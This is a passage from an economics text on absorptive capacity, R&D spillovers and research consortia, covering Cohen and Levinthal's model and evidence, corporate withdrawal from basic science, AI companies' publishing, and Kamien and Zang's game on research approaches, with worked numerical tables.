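A firm that cut its own research from 10 units to 2 would lose about 41 units of knowledge. Only 8 of those are its own findings, and the other 33 are other people's findings that it could no longer use. With no laboratory, it would gain no knowledge, although all 100 units of other people's findings would still be available.

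A firm may run a laboratory solely to learn from outside research. If a unit of knowledge is worth 0.4 to the firm and a unit of research costs 1, research that produced only its own findings would lose money. But with 100 units of knowledge available outside, the firm does best with 15.8 units of research, because the last unit then brings in 2.5 units of knowledge, worth exactly what it cost. If a consortium doubled the outside knowledge to 200 units, the best amount of research would rise to 26.5. On the view that shared research replaces a firm's own, it should fall.

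That result depends on every unit of knowledge being worth the same. If the hundredth unit is worth much less than the first, a firm that receives a lot from outside gains less from additional knowledge from any source, and firms in a bigger consortium could still shrink their laboratories.

The shape of γ also matters, because in the illustration the first few researchers a firm hires add more to γ than later ones do. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don’t Rush*, uses a formula of this kind but suggests that an S-shaped curve might be more realistic. With such a curve, a very small team would absorb almost nothing, and adding one person would hardly help. Aghion and Jaravel similarly conclude that more outside knowledge may not increase the incentive to learn for firms and countries with very little absorptive capacity.

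The model also makes two simplifications that matter for consortia. First, it is static, so only a firm's current research helps it learn. If absorptive capacity accumulates, as in Cohen and Levinthal's account of lockout, a firm could cut its laboratory this year and still learn from outside research for a while, using what its staff already know. Second, the model assumes that outside knowledge reaches a firm without any search. Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, adds a cost of searching and finds that search and in-house research make each other more productive. A consortium that delivers its reports to members saves them much of the search, which on this argument would make their laboratories more valuable.

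### When spillovers encourage research

Take n identical firms, each of which chooses its research while treating the others' research as given. Let V be the profit a firm gains from one more unit of usable knowledge, and L the profit it loses when one rival gains a unit. If a unit of research costs 1, the firm expands its laboratory until

V[1 + γ′(βX + K)] − (n − 1)Lβγ = 1,

where γ′ is the rate at which the absorbed fraction rises with the firm's own research. The first term is what the firm gains from another unit of research: a unit of new knowledge, plus a slightly larger share of everything other people have found. The second term is the damage. A fraction β of the new unit leaks out, and each of the n − 1 rivals absorbs a fraction γ of the leak.

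An increase in β makes both terms larger. The firm has more to learn, which adds Vγ′X to the return on research, but its rivals also get more of its findings, which takes away (n − 1)Lγ. Because the firms are identical, X equals (n − 1)x, and the gain is larger than the damage when

xγ′/γ > L/V.

The left side is the percentage by which the absorbed fraction rises when a firm does 1% more research. The right side measures how much the firms' progress harms their rivals. So spillovers encourage research if a firm's own research greatly increases what it can absorb and a rival's progress does it little harm. In the older models, a firm absorbs everything whatever it does, so γ is 1, γ′ is 0, and the only remaining effect is the harm from rivals' progress.

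This condition holds V and L fixed. According to Dreyfus, Cohen and Levinthal assume that V falls as a firm or its rivals learn more. A higher β increases every firm's knowledge, so it can weaken the incentive to do research even when the condition is met.

With γ equal to x/(x + 10), the left side is 10/(x + 10), the fraction of outside knowledge that the firm fails to absorb. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's two-firm model, a firm's own cost matters twice as much as its rival's, and L is half of V, so the condition holds as long as each firm absorbs less than half of the knowledge that leaks. If five firms compete in the same way, L is a fifth of V, and the limit rises to 80%. This is why Cohen and Levinthal expect spillovers to do less harm to research in more competitive industries, where each rival matters less.

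The next table adds costly learning to the earlier invented example of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, using the same demand and cost figures. All research leaks, and no knowledge comes from outside the industry. The first column shows how much research a firm must do itself to absorb half of what leaks, which was 10 in the illustration above. The last column shows how much research each firm would do if the same fraction reached it without effort.

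| Research needed to absorb half | Fraction absorbed | Research per firm | Research per firm, same fraction without effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (effortless) | 100% | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 73% | 27.2 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 25% | 33.5 | 25.7 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 29.3 | 28.3 |
| No absorption possible | 0% | 28.6 | 28.6 |

When firms can learn from spillovers without effort, research falls by half, from 28.6 to 14.3. When learning takes some work, most of that loss disappears. In the middle row, firms do more research than they would without spillovers, so spillovers encourage research in that case. Aghion and Jaravel point out that the comparison is with a world without spillovers, and that firms may still do less research than would be best for society.

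Research rises by 19.2 between the first row and the middle row, but only 7.8 of that is research done in order to learn. The other 11.4 arises because the rival absorbs less, so a firm keeps more of the benefit of its own findings. Cohen and Levinthal describe both effects. The distinction matters for any test, because high research spending in a field where learning is hard could reflect either one.

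Grünfeld adds costly learning to the same two-firm model and is more sceptical than Cohen and Levinthal. According to Grünfeld, they worked out only the first-order effects of absorptive capacity and referred readers to a technical note with numerical simulations for the rest. When a firm learns more easily from its rival, the rival has a reason to do less research, which leaves less to learn. Grünfeld finds that the need to do research in order to learn increases research spending only if the market is small or the effect of research on learning is weak. The table is consistent with this, since research is above 28.6 when the effect is weak (rows for 100 and 1,000) and below it when the effect is strong (row for 10).

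### What makes learning hard

The model needs some account of δ, the difficulty of absorption. Cohen and Levinthal name five features of knowledge that should make a firm's own research more important for learning:

- The knowledge is complex.
- It fits the firm's needs poorly. A university laboratory doing basic research has no particular firm in mind, whereas a contract laboratory or a supplier often does.
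- The field moves fast, so a firm needs a larger staff to keep up with it.
- The field is cumulative, so nobody can follow the latest findings without knowing the earlier ones.
- Little of the knowledge is codified.

Cohen and Levinthal admit that the list may be incomplete. A consortium has some control over the second feature, by choosing projects that suit its members, and over the last, by writing up its results well. It has little control over how fast the field advances.

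Cohen and Levinthal assume that an extra unit of research adds more to the fraction of knowledge a firm absorbs when that knowledge is harder to learn. Leahy and Neary find this implausible for knowledge that is almost impossible to absorb. The table above shows that, without this assumption, research per firm first rises and then falls back as learning gets harder, because a firm that can learn almost nothing has no reason to try.

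### The data

Cohen and Levinthal tested the model with data from two sources. One was the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition authority, which had collected sales and research spending for each line of business that a large company operated. A firm making both drugs and paint, for example, reported each separately. Their sample has 1,719 business units belonging to 318 firms in 151 lines of business. They set out to explain each unit's research intensity, meaning its company-funded research spending between 1975 and 1977 as a percentage of its sales.

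*Firm Size and R&D Intensity* (Cohen, Levin and Mowery, 1987) uses the same sample. The Commission's records covered 2,494 usable units, but survey data existed for only some of their industries, which cut the number to 1,719. Almost all the firms were among the thousand largest manufacturers in the country. About a quarter of the units did no research in at least one of the three years. Among the units that did research, industry accounted for nearly half of the variation in research intensity. Measured industry characteristics accounted for about half of that, so the data left out much of what makes some industries more research-intensive than others.

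The industry characteristics came from a survey of research managers. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) report answers from 650 managers in more than a hundred manufacturing industries. The managers described their industry as a whole, mostly on seven-point scales, such as one from "not at all effective" to "very effective". These scales have no common standard for what a 5 means, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. Levin and colleagues concede that there was "undeniably much noise in the data", though they found that their main results held under several ways of weighting and dividing the answers.

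The managers gave independent research the highest average score as a way to learn about a rival's new technology (4.8 for processes and 5.0 for products). Licensing came next for processes, and taking the product apart came next for products. Talking to the rival's employees scored lowest, at 3.6. Independent research may just duplicate the rival's work, which is the waste a consortium ought to remove. But one manager told Levin and colleagues that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's research in areas where it was not imitating anyone.

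Copying was also expensive. In 109 of 127 industries, the typical answer was that duplicating a major new product without a patent would cost more than half of what the innovator had spent on research, or that nobody could do it in time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge is almost free to reuse. However, these are estimates of what an industry's firms would typically pay, so they do not show that a firm with a bigger laboratory would pay less.

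### Basic and applied science

The survey did not measure how hard it was to learn, so Cohen and Levinthal had to infer it. They relied mainly on the second feature in their list, fit. Managers had rated how relevant eleven sciences were to technical progress in their industry. Cohen and Levinthal took a high rating to mean that the science produced a lot of useful knowledge. They assumed that the four basic sciences (biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics) were less targeted at firms' needs than the seven applied ones, such as metallurgy and medical science, and therefore harder to learn from. If the model is right, a relevant basic science should lead firms to do more research than an equally relevant applied science does.

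The results fit this prediction. Cohen and Levinthal estimated one common coefficient for the basic sciences, 0.189, and another for the applied sciences, −0.080. If managers in an industry rated a basic science one point more relevant, units in that industry spent an extra 0.189% of sales on research, other things being equal. If they rated an applied science one point more relevant, units spent 0.080% of sales less. One more point for all four basic sciences would correspond to extra research spending of about 0.76% of sales. The difference between the two coefficients was statistically significant with all three estimation methods.

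Computer science did not fit the pattern, because its coefficient was about as high as those of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that it was hard to learn from, despite being applied, because it changed so rapidly. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and with five features to choose from, they could usually have found one that fit. They also moved geology, which Levin and colleagues had classed as basic, to the applied group, arguing that it is an inductive science that mining and oil firms use intensively.

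A more serious difficulty is that industries close to basic science may have better research prospects. Cohen and Levinthal say that an advance in knowledge promises a much bigger improvement in semiconductors than in steel. Chip makers would then spend more on research even if they learned nothing from anybody else. Cohen and Levinthal's fuller model includes this kind of opportunity, and they report the same qualitative results for it as for the amount of outside knowledge. That is reassuring about the model, but it also means that either kind of opportunity could have produced the pattern in the spending figures.

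The coefficient for applied science was negative. If this is more than noise, firms did less research where useful applied knowledge was plentiful, as they would if outside findings replaced their own. Consortia often work on problems their members have chosen, so their findings may be more like applied knowledge than basic science. If so, the test results would suggest that members of an applied consortium have little reason to keep a large laboratory for the sake of learning.

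### Universities, government and suppliers

Cohen and Levinthal made a second, similar prediction about sources of knowledge. Before looking at the results, they ranked four outside sources from least to most targeted: universities, government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers. They predicted that research spending would rise more with the importance of a less targeted source than with that of a more targeted one.

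The coefficients came out in the predicted order. This is better evidence than the result for computer science, because Cohen and Levinthal had committed to a ranking in advance. But the differences between adjacent sources in the ranking were often too small to distinguish from chance. Government laboratories differed significantly from materials suppliers with two of the three estimation methods, and materials suppliers differed significantly from equipment suppliers with the third. Cohen and Levinthal report no significant difference between universities and government laboratories.

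Cohen and Levinthal made no prediction about customers, whose suggestions range from a vague wish to a nearly finished design. The coefficient for customers was consistently high, which they think may reflect demand. In industries where customers were an important source of ideas, making products that stood out from rivals' was also important. If so, demand might also affect the coefficients for other sources.

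### Spillovers and research intensity

To test the model's most distinctive claim, Cohen and Levinthal needed a measure of spillovers. Survey respondents had rated how well six methods, including patents, secrecy and lead time, protected the advantages of an innovation. Cohen and Levinthal took the highest score in each industry as its level of appropriability and treated high appropriability as a sign of low spillovers.

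Greater appropriability encouraged research more in industries that relied mainly on applied science than in those that relied on basic science. Spillovers thus discouraged research less where learning was presumably harder, as the model predicts. Appropriability also mattered more in industries where a few firms had most of the sales, which fits the model because a spillover does more damage when there are only a few rivals and each one matters.

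Cohen and Levinthal examined whether spillovers ever increased research on balance by looking separately at the four broad industries for which they had enough data. In chemicals and electrical equipment, research intensity rose with spillovers after controlling for demand and technological opportunity. They do not report such an increase for food processing or machinery. When they used a method that also counted business units doing no research, the results for chemicals and electrical equipment fell just short of statistical significance. Cohen and Levinthal say that this was not a direct test of their model.

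Cohen and Levinthal's measure of spillovers is open to question. A firm with an excellent sales force can profit from an invention that everybody understands, so a high score for sales effort is weak evidence of how much knowledge has leaked. Cohen and Levinthal partly meet this objection by counting as spillovers only knowledge that is still valuable to the firm receiving it. But in the same data, Cohen and colleagues found that the measure was not closely related to the time or money it took to imitate an innovation, although imitation should be faster and less expensive where more knowledge leaks. The measure also had little room to vary between industries. In the survey results that Levin and colleagues published, at least one means of protecting new products scored above 5 out of 7 in 119 of 130 industries.

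A positive effect of spillovers could also have another cause. Levin and Reiss, who used similar data, modelled firms whose own research and rivals' research are imperfect substitutes. They found that when more research on processes leaks out, firms may do more research on products. A firm might do this because its rivals' findings make its own projects more valuable, even if those findings take no effort to absorb.

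### What the spending figures cannot show

Cohen and Levinthal observed what firms spent on research and what managers thought of their industries, and they inferred that firms were spending in order to learn. They did not measure learning itself, so their data do not show whether a unit with a larger laboratory recognised more outside findings or used them sooner. The data also do not separate money spent on following other people's work from money spent on inventions. The model has no such division, because the same research serves both purposes.

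The test compares industries at one time, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Managers in an industry that does a lot of research may rate science as more relevant because their own staff use it every day. The questionnaire dates from 1983, several years after the spending it was meant to explain, so past research could have influenced the answers. Later studies help with this problem by following firms and industries over several years as the knowledge around them changes.

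Industry averages are also a poor guide to how large a laboratory any one firm needs. Two makers of electrical equipment had the same scores for science and spillovers in this test, even if one needed to do more research than the other in order to learn. None of the variables recorded whether a firm took part in joint research. The spending took place before MCC and SEMATECH existed, when the outside knowledge in the model came mostly from rivals, universities, government laboratories and suppliers.

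## The view that basic research and publication buy access to outside science

In Cohen and Levinthal's model, university science is available to every firm, and a firm's own research determines how much of it the firm can use. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg thought that a firm might also need research to get into the circles where scientists discuss new work. In *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990), he asked why a company would pay for basic research when the results are so uncertain and hard to keep from rivals. One answer was that taking part in a research community may be the best way to stay in touch with it, and he called basic research a ticket of admission to an information network.

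Rosenberg gave other reasons why firms do basic research. It can be a very long-term investment, which suits established firms that plan far ahead. Where a government is the only buyer, basic research can also show that a firm is competent. Some basic findings are accidents. In 1964 two radio astronomers at Bell Labs, AT&T's laboratory, found radiation left over from the Big Bang while trying to get rid of static in an antenna. Scientists may also drift towards questions that interest them more than their employer. A firm whose basic research arises in these ways did not undertake it to gain access to outside science, though it may gain that access anyway.

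### What the ticket buys

Cohen and Levinthal argue that a company whose staff do research can follow new work. The company would have this benefit even if it kept all its own results secret.

Publishing can also help a company's scientists learn what academics leave out of their papers, such as failed experiments. Academics have little reason to tell a stranger about these, but they may talk more freely to someone who has a reputation in the field or useful results to offer in return. A company's scientists earn that reputation by publishing, and their papers also give academics results in exchange for what they share.

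Publishing also helps companies recruit. Many scientists want to publish, so a company that lets them can hire people who would otherwise work elsewhere. These recruits bring their knowledge of the field and their contacts in it.

Another reason to publish, according to Shvadron (2025) in *Bread Upon the Waters*, is that outside scientists may build on a firm's paper and produce something the firm can use. This is hard to test because a good paper attracts more follow-on work and is also more likely to lead to a product. Shvadron (2024), in *Essays on Corporate Science and Firms' Interactions with Academia*, therefore used the partly random assignment of articles to journal issues to study papers that US firms published between 1990 and 2012. More follow-on work by outsiders led firms to do more research and patenting of their own. The benefit was larger for technological leaders and in emerging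 fields.

Members of a consortium already have access to its findings because they have paid for them, but they might need to do and publish their own basic research to get access to other outside science. A consortium could try to get that access for all its members by publishing its work and dealing with universities on their behalf. Its staff could then pass on what they heard, but a member with no scientists might still be unable to understand it.

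### Evidence from drug companies

Much of the early evidence comes from the drug industry. Gambardella (1992), in *Competitive advantages from in-house scientific research*, studied the 14 largest US-based drug makers from 1973 to 1986. Companies that published more scientific papers also had more patents, even after controlling for the scale of their R&D. In case studies of a few large companies, those with better in-house research programmes used outside science more effectively.

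Fourteen companies is a small sample, and the statistics do not show where the ideas behind the patents came from. A company with excellent scientists would publish good papers and make patentable discoveries even if it never used an outside finding. The case studies deal with outside science more directly, but they depend on judgements about which programmes were better.

Cockburn and Henderson (1998), in *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, describe in-house basic research and internal incentives to publish as investments in absorptive capacity. They measured each company's "connectedness" to outside scientists by the papers its own scientists wrote jointly with publicly funded researchers. Better-connected companies were organised differently internally and did better at discovering drugs.

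The timing of the gains supports the view that basic research gives firms access to outside science, since that access should be more valuable when there is more to learn. Before the late 1970s, science-oriented drug discovery seems to have made companies little more productive. Companies that adopted it later had substantially more productive R&D, partly because knowledge of biology and biochemistry was growing so fast. It is odd, though, that the rest of the industry was slow to follow if the gains were so large.

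*Scale, Scope and Spillovers* uses internal data on individual research programmes at ten major drug companies and suggests that variety matters as well as size. It reports no increasing returns to scale, so doubling a programme's budget did not more than double its results. But programmes benefited from being part of a larger and more diversified R&D effort, partly because the company absorbed knowledge better. A consortium member that closed whole lines of research might therefore lose more than one that trimmed each of them.

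Drug companies may be an unusually favourable case. Their work is close to university science, and patents protect their products better than in most industries, so they lose less by publishing.

### Research or connections?

A coauthored paper is evidence of both a personal tie and research, so Cockburn and Henderson's measure does not show which of the two helps. If personal ties are enough, a company could pay some professors as consultants and do without most of its laboratory.

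*Harnessing Academic Science for Corporate Technology* offers a way to separate the effect of personal connections from the effect of a finding's content. The study maps the connections between nearly all the academic life scientists and corporate inventors who appear on US patents, then compares "paper twins", which are papers by independent academic teams that reported nearly identical findings at about the same time. Suppose a company's inventor has a former co-author on one team and knows nobody on the other. If the company's patents are more likely to cite the former co-author's paper, the content of the finding cannot be the reason, because both papers report it.

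Close ties between inventors and academics mattered, where "close" means no more than two steps apart, such as a colleague of a colleague. But how well inventors could use these ties depended heavily on whether they did research themselves and how well their expertise matched the academics' work. A company that closed its laboratory but kept its contacts would probably get much less value from them.

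The design accounts well for differences between findings but less well for differences between inventors, since those who do research may simply be more capable. A patent that cites only one of two papers reporting the same finding shows which team the inventors were following, but a company that overlooked one paper could still have learned the same thing from the other.

### Why large firms withdrew from science

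*The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) documents that large American firms mostly withdrew from scientific research between 1980 and 2006. If doing research gives firms access to outside science, they should have kept funding it as science grew. An earlier version of the paper, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), covers 1,014 listed companies with at least one patent and about 312,000 scientific articles by their employees.

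| | 1980 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms publishing in the year | 18% | about 5% |
| Share of firms patenting in the year | 15% | just under 25% |
| Extra market value with 10% more published research | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Extra market value with 10% more patents | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The last two rows convert the paper's estimates into percentages. The firms kept R&D spending at about 3% of sales throughout, but shifted from research towards development. The arrival of new firms that did no science explains only part of this shift, because firms that had published also cut back, by roughly 3% a year.

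Arora and colleagues argue that firms published less because they did less science, not because they kept more of it secret. A firm worried about leaks should first stop publishing in applied journals, where articles are closest to a product, but the decline was in basic journals. Acquirers also stopped paying more for companies that had published more, although those companies' scientific skills would be just as useful to an acquirer that preferred secrecy.

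Science did not become less useful either. Patents continued to cite scientific articles at the same rate, and the articles were no older than before. Firms with more publications cited articles that were a few months newer on average, and this advantage did not shrink over the period. Arora and colleagues caution that such firms may simply work on newer things. If the advantage does come from their research, then doing research still gave firms access to outside science in 2007, but most firms had decided that this access was not worth the cost.

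One reason may be that firms could now buy much of the outside science that their own basic research and publication had given them access to. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, report that American universities' patent applications rose from about 5,000 in 1995 to more than 20,000 in 2015, and that the number of start-ups formed each year around university inventions rose from under 200 to over 900. A start-up sells a finding already turned into an invention, which a large firm can absorb more easily than a journal article.

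The large firm still has to judge what it is buying, but a modest laboratory may be enough for that. In 1876 the Pennsylvania Railroad opened one in Altoona to test supplies such as steel rails and lubricating oils. The railroad quickly adopted many important innovations, most of them from independent inventors such as George Westinghouse.

A firm could close a laboratory that still absorbs outside science as well as it ever did. Suppose the laboratory costs 10 a year, its own inventions earn 6, and the university science it brings in earns 7, so the firm gains 3 by keeping it. Then start-ups begin to sell most of the same science in finished form, and the laboratory's access is worth only 3 more than what the firm could buy. The laboratory's yearly value falls to 9, and the firm loses 1 a year by keeping it.

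This account fits some firms better than others. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America*, sorted American companies between 1945 and 1980 into three groups. A small number of Leaders did frontier research in the hope of a breakthrough, Absorbers did research mainly to use other people's discoveries, and Followers made small improvements with older science. The need for absorptive laboratories declined once universities and start-ups began to commercialise academic discoveries, while a few Leaders went on investing in basic science. By the same reasoning, a consortium that delivered usable results would give an Absorber much more reason than a Leader to close its laboratory.

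Firms may also have withdrawn from science because rivals were using their research. Xerox's PARC laboratory invented the graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, found that firms do more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it. They studied about 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cite them. According to the 2020 working version of the paper, firms' own patents and their rivals' patents both became more likely to cite corporate science, but rivals' citations grew faster.

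A firm that does research to invent things, and worries about leaks, would behave as both findings describe even if its research gave it no access to outside research. Shvadron likewise found that when firms lost some patent protection, they did less further research in the affected areas. A laboratory that supplies ideas for the firm's own patents may also help it follow outside work, but citations to the firm's own papers cannot show whether it does.

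The origins of American corporate research also fit poorly with the view that firms do basic research to gain access to outside science. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, found that large firms were especially likely to invest in sciences where American universities lagged behind the frontier. A firm that wanted access to its local universities would have chosen sciences in which they were strong. These firms seem to have been making up for what the universities lacked, although some may have wanted access to European science, which was then ahead.

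In *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem and the challenge of translating science*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) found that patents use less novel science than they once did, and that the drop goes together with large firms' withdrawal from research, especially in the physical sciences. This is some evidence that firms lost touch with new work when they stopped doing research, but the same drop would occur if novel science had become harder to apply, since firms would then have had less reason to do it or to cite it.

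### Whether more university science leads firms to do more research

On Rosenberg's view, firms should do more research when universities produce more relevant science, because access to that science is then worth more. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, which covers listed American firms between 1980 and 2015. A later section considers the same question for rivals, suppliers and other sources of knowledge.

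A breakthrough can lead universities and companies to do more research at the same time without either affecting the other, so a simple comparison would mislead. Arora and colleagues instead used changes in federal research budgets that they could predict from the political make-up of congressional subcommittees. A firm that publishes in fields funded by a particular agency is more exposed to changes in that agency's budget. The researchers also separated university output into publications, PhD graduates and patents. The table gives the estimated effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the firms in the data differ.

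| Increase in relevant university output | Firm's patents | Firm's publications | Scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | little effect | little effect | little effect |
| PhD graduates | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |

The average firm hardly responded to university publications, which are what basic research and publication are supposed to help it use. University patents displaced corporate research, as Arora and Gambardella's division of innovative labour would suggest. But firms' profits also fell, which should not have happened if they were simply buying inventions more cheaply. Arora and colleagues infer that start-ups were using the universities' inventions to compete with established firms.

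The result for graduates is harder to interpret. Graduates bring what they learned at university to the firm, including unwritten knowledge, so the result could mean that firms get access to science mainly by hiring. But a larger supply of graduates also makes research cheaper to staff, so a firm would do more of it even if the recruits brought no outside knowledge.

The average also hides differences between firms. The published version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, reports that university publications encouraged corporate innovation more in the life sciences and among firms near the technological frontier. These firms are the most likely to have scientists who can follow academic work. Others may have too little absorptive capacity to respond, so the weak average does not show that absorptive capacity is useless, though it does suggest that most listed firms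 were not doing research to keep up with academic journals.

### Publication by AI companies

Companies that work on artificial intelligence (AI) went against the general trend. Corporate papers rose from 10% of those at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading venue for AI research, in 2004 to 30% in 2016, according to figures that Arora and colleagues quote. AI's share of companies' scientific output rose from 11% in 2014 to 29% in 2019.

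Each of the motives for publishing could apply to AI companies. They recruited heavily from universities, where researchers expected to publish, and outsiders improved what the companies released. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google benefited from the follow-on research as scientists elsewhere built on it, but OpenAI also used the design for its GPT models, which later competed with Google's products.

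Companies have since become more guarded about publishing. Hemmadi's *Publish or profit* describes firms closing off a traditionally open field as they try to make money from AI. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size and how it was trained, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

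Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's account of spillovers fits this change well. Publishing harms a company more once its rivals sell similar products, so it should publish less, starting with the subjects closest to those products. A six-month delay gives the company some lead time, and its researchers still eventually get credit for their work.

Doing research may help a company's staff understand outside science, while publishing may make academics willing to talk to them. These two mechanisms are hard to tell apart in a company that does both, but the growth of secrecy could help to separate them. If research matters because it helps staff understand outside findings, a company that keeps its researchers but stops publishing should pick up those findings as quickly as before. If academics' willingness to talk depends on publication, the company should start to hear about new work later than its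 more open rivals.

If companies publish partly to attract researchers, a company that restricts publication on its own should lose researchers to its competitors. But if all the leading companies restrict it at about the same time, a researcher who wants to work on the largest models has nowhere more open to go, and the restrictions may do each company little harm. Companies may also have less reason than before to publish in the hope of follow-on research, since few outsiders have the computing power to build on work with the largest models.

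A fall in AI companies' publications could reflect more secrecy rather than less research. The check for secrecy that Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi used would be hard to apply, because it relies on separating basic articles from commercially sensitive ones, and an AI paper on how to train a model can be both.

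## The view that firms choose how easily they learn from rivals

Cohen and Levinthal treat the difficulty of learning from rivals as a fixed feature of a field. In *Meet me halfway*, Kamien and Zang (2000) let each firm choose how difficult it is. A chip maker that builds its own instruments and works with unusual materials produces findings its rivals can hardly use, but it also learns little from theirs. If it uses the same equipment and processes as everyone else, findings pass easily in both directions. Members of a consortium can choose together, and in Kamien and Zang's model they choose an approach that lets them learn without doing research of their own.

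### A game in three stages

Two firms each choose a research approach, then a research budget, and then how much to produce. Before each new stage, both firms know what the other chose in the last one. The approach is δ, which runs from 0 (broad) to 1 (firm-specific). The total amount by which research lowers firm 1's unit cost, its effective research, is

x₁ + (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)β · x₁^δ₁ · x₂^(1 − δ₁).

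The first term is firm 1's own findings, and the rest is what it learns from firm 2. As before, β is the share that leaks out. The factors 1 − δ₁ and 1 − δ₂ reduce what firm 1 learns as its own approach and firm 2's, respectively, become more specific. The last part is a weighted geometric average of the two firms' research, in which firm 1's research has weight δ₁. The more specific firm 1's approach, the more its learning depends on its own research.

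Firm 2's formula is the same with the subscripts swapped, so it contains the same two factors in brackets. A firm that chooses a specific approach to stop its findings leaking out therefore also stops itself from learning from its rival.

In the invented case below, firm 2 does 40 units of research and β is 0.5. The last three columns show how much firm 1 learns from firm 2.

| Firm 1's approach δ₁ | Firm 2's approach δ₂ | With no research of its own | With 10 units | With 20 units |
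|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Firm 1's own research affects how much it learns only in the third and fourth rows. With a fully broad approach, firm 1 learns just as much without a laboratory. A laboratory of any size also fails to help it learn if its approach is fully specific.

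### What consortium members choose

Kamien and Zang find that firms that set their research budgets jointly choose identical broad approaches. In the earlier example of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, two partners that share everything and set budgets jointly would each earn 2,000 with broad approaches and 1,250 with firm-specific ones.

Firms that set their budgets separately choose firm-specific approaches, according to Kamien and Zang, because a rival that learns from them will have lower costs and take some of their sales. They choose broad approaches only if there is no danger of helping a rival. (When β is 0 the approach makes no difference in the formula, so the firms would have no reason to avoid a broad one.)

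When both approaches are fully broad, the formula becomes x₁ + βx₂, which is the free-spillover case of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin. The members still do research, because somebody has to produce the findings, but none of them needs its own research to use another member's. Grünfeld takes the title *Meet me halfway* to mean that a firm has to invest in research to benefit from other firms' findings. That is true of the formula except when the firm's approach is fully broad, which is the approach the consortium in the model chooses.

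Competitors that choose fully specific approaches do not do research in order to learn either, because they cannot learn from each other. The need to learn increases research only when approaches are between fully broad and fully specific. With β at 0.5 and separate budgets, each firm in the example does 22.2 units of research if both approaches are broad, 28.6 if both are specific, and 30.9 if both are halfway between. Kamien and Zang's model therefore includes absorptive capacity, but the firms in it choose approaches that make it irrelevant.

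### Why competitors might also choose the same approach

Wiethaus (2005), in *Business Strategies Towards the Creation, Absorption and Dissemination of New Technologies*, argues that Kamien and Zang found only one of two equilibria for firms with separate budgets. An equilibrium is a pair of approaches that neither firm would want to change on its own. In the second equilibrium, the competitors choose broad, identical approaches, much as consortium members do.

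The same example shows why competitors might want this. Budgets are separate and β is 0.5.

| | Both approaches broad | At least one firm-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Research per firm | 22.2 | 28.6 |
| Fall in each firm's unit cost | 33.3 | 28.6 |
| Each firm's spending on research | 494 | 816 |
| Each firm's profit | 1,481 | 1,020 |

With firm-specific approaches, a firm's rival cannot copy any saving it finds, so each has to spend heavily to avoid falling behind. Each spends 816, and they end up level. With broad approaches, half of any saving goes to the rival, so a firm gains less by getting ahead and loses less by falling behind. Both firms do less research, yet their costs fall further because each also uses the other's findings.

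Both outcomes are equilibria. If firm 2 chooses a broad approach, firm 1 earns 1,481 by doing the same and 1,020 by choosing a specific one, so it also chooses a broad approach. If firm 2 chooses a specific approach, 1 − δ₂ is zero and nothing passes between the firms, so firm 1 earns 1,020 whatever it does and has no reason to change.

Wiethaus thinks firms are more likely to settle on broad R&D approaches than specific ones. A firm with a specific approach loses nothing by switching to a broad one, even if its rival does not follow, and it gains a good deal if the rival does. When β is very high, firms also worry about free riding, because each would rather wait for the other's results. Wiethaus finds that they may respond by making their approaches slightly specific, but only when β is above about 0.88.

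Kamien and Zang's formula does not support their claim that competitors will always avoid broad approaches when findings can leak. Wiethaus simulated that formula and found both equilibria, as in Wiethaus's main model, with fully broad approaches at a β of 0.5 and fairly broad ones at a β of 1. Wiethaus also reports that Kamien and Zang agreed that one step of their calculation was correct only for fully specific approaches. Bae (2016), in *R&D Spillovers with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, suggests that the two papers disagree because they use different formulas. Wiethaus's main model does leave a firm's own research out of what it learns from its rival, but Wiethaus's results also differ from Kamien and Zang's when the formula is the same.

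Also in 2005, Gil Moltó, Georgantzís and Orts Ríos reached a similar result with a different model in *Cooperative R&D with endogenous technology differentiation*. Each firm picks a technology on a line from 0 to 1, and more knowledge leaks between the firms when their technologies are closer. Firms with separate budgets prefer a spillover between 0.9 and 1, so they want to use the same or nearly the same technology. The firm-specific equilibrium disappears, because either firm can move closer to its rival without the rival's consent.

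The firms may still have trouble agreeing on a technology. If each would be happy with either of two technologies and they decide at the same time, they may pick different ones. Gil Moltó and colleagues suggest that firms try to solve this problem by forming research joint ventures or patent pools, in which they license related patents to each other. Their examples include the pools formed around DVD and MPEG-2 video in the late 1990s. On this account, firms might join a consortium to agree on a technology even if they did not expect to save money on their laboratories.

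### When findings leak in only one direction

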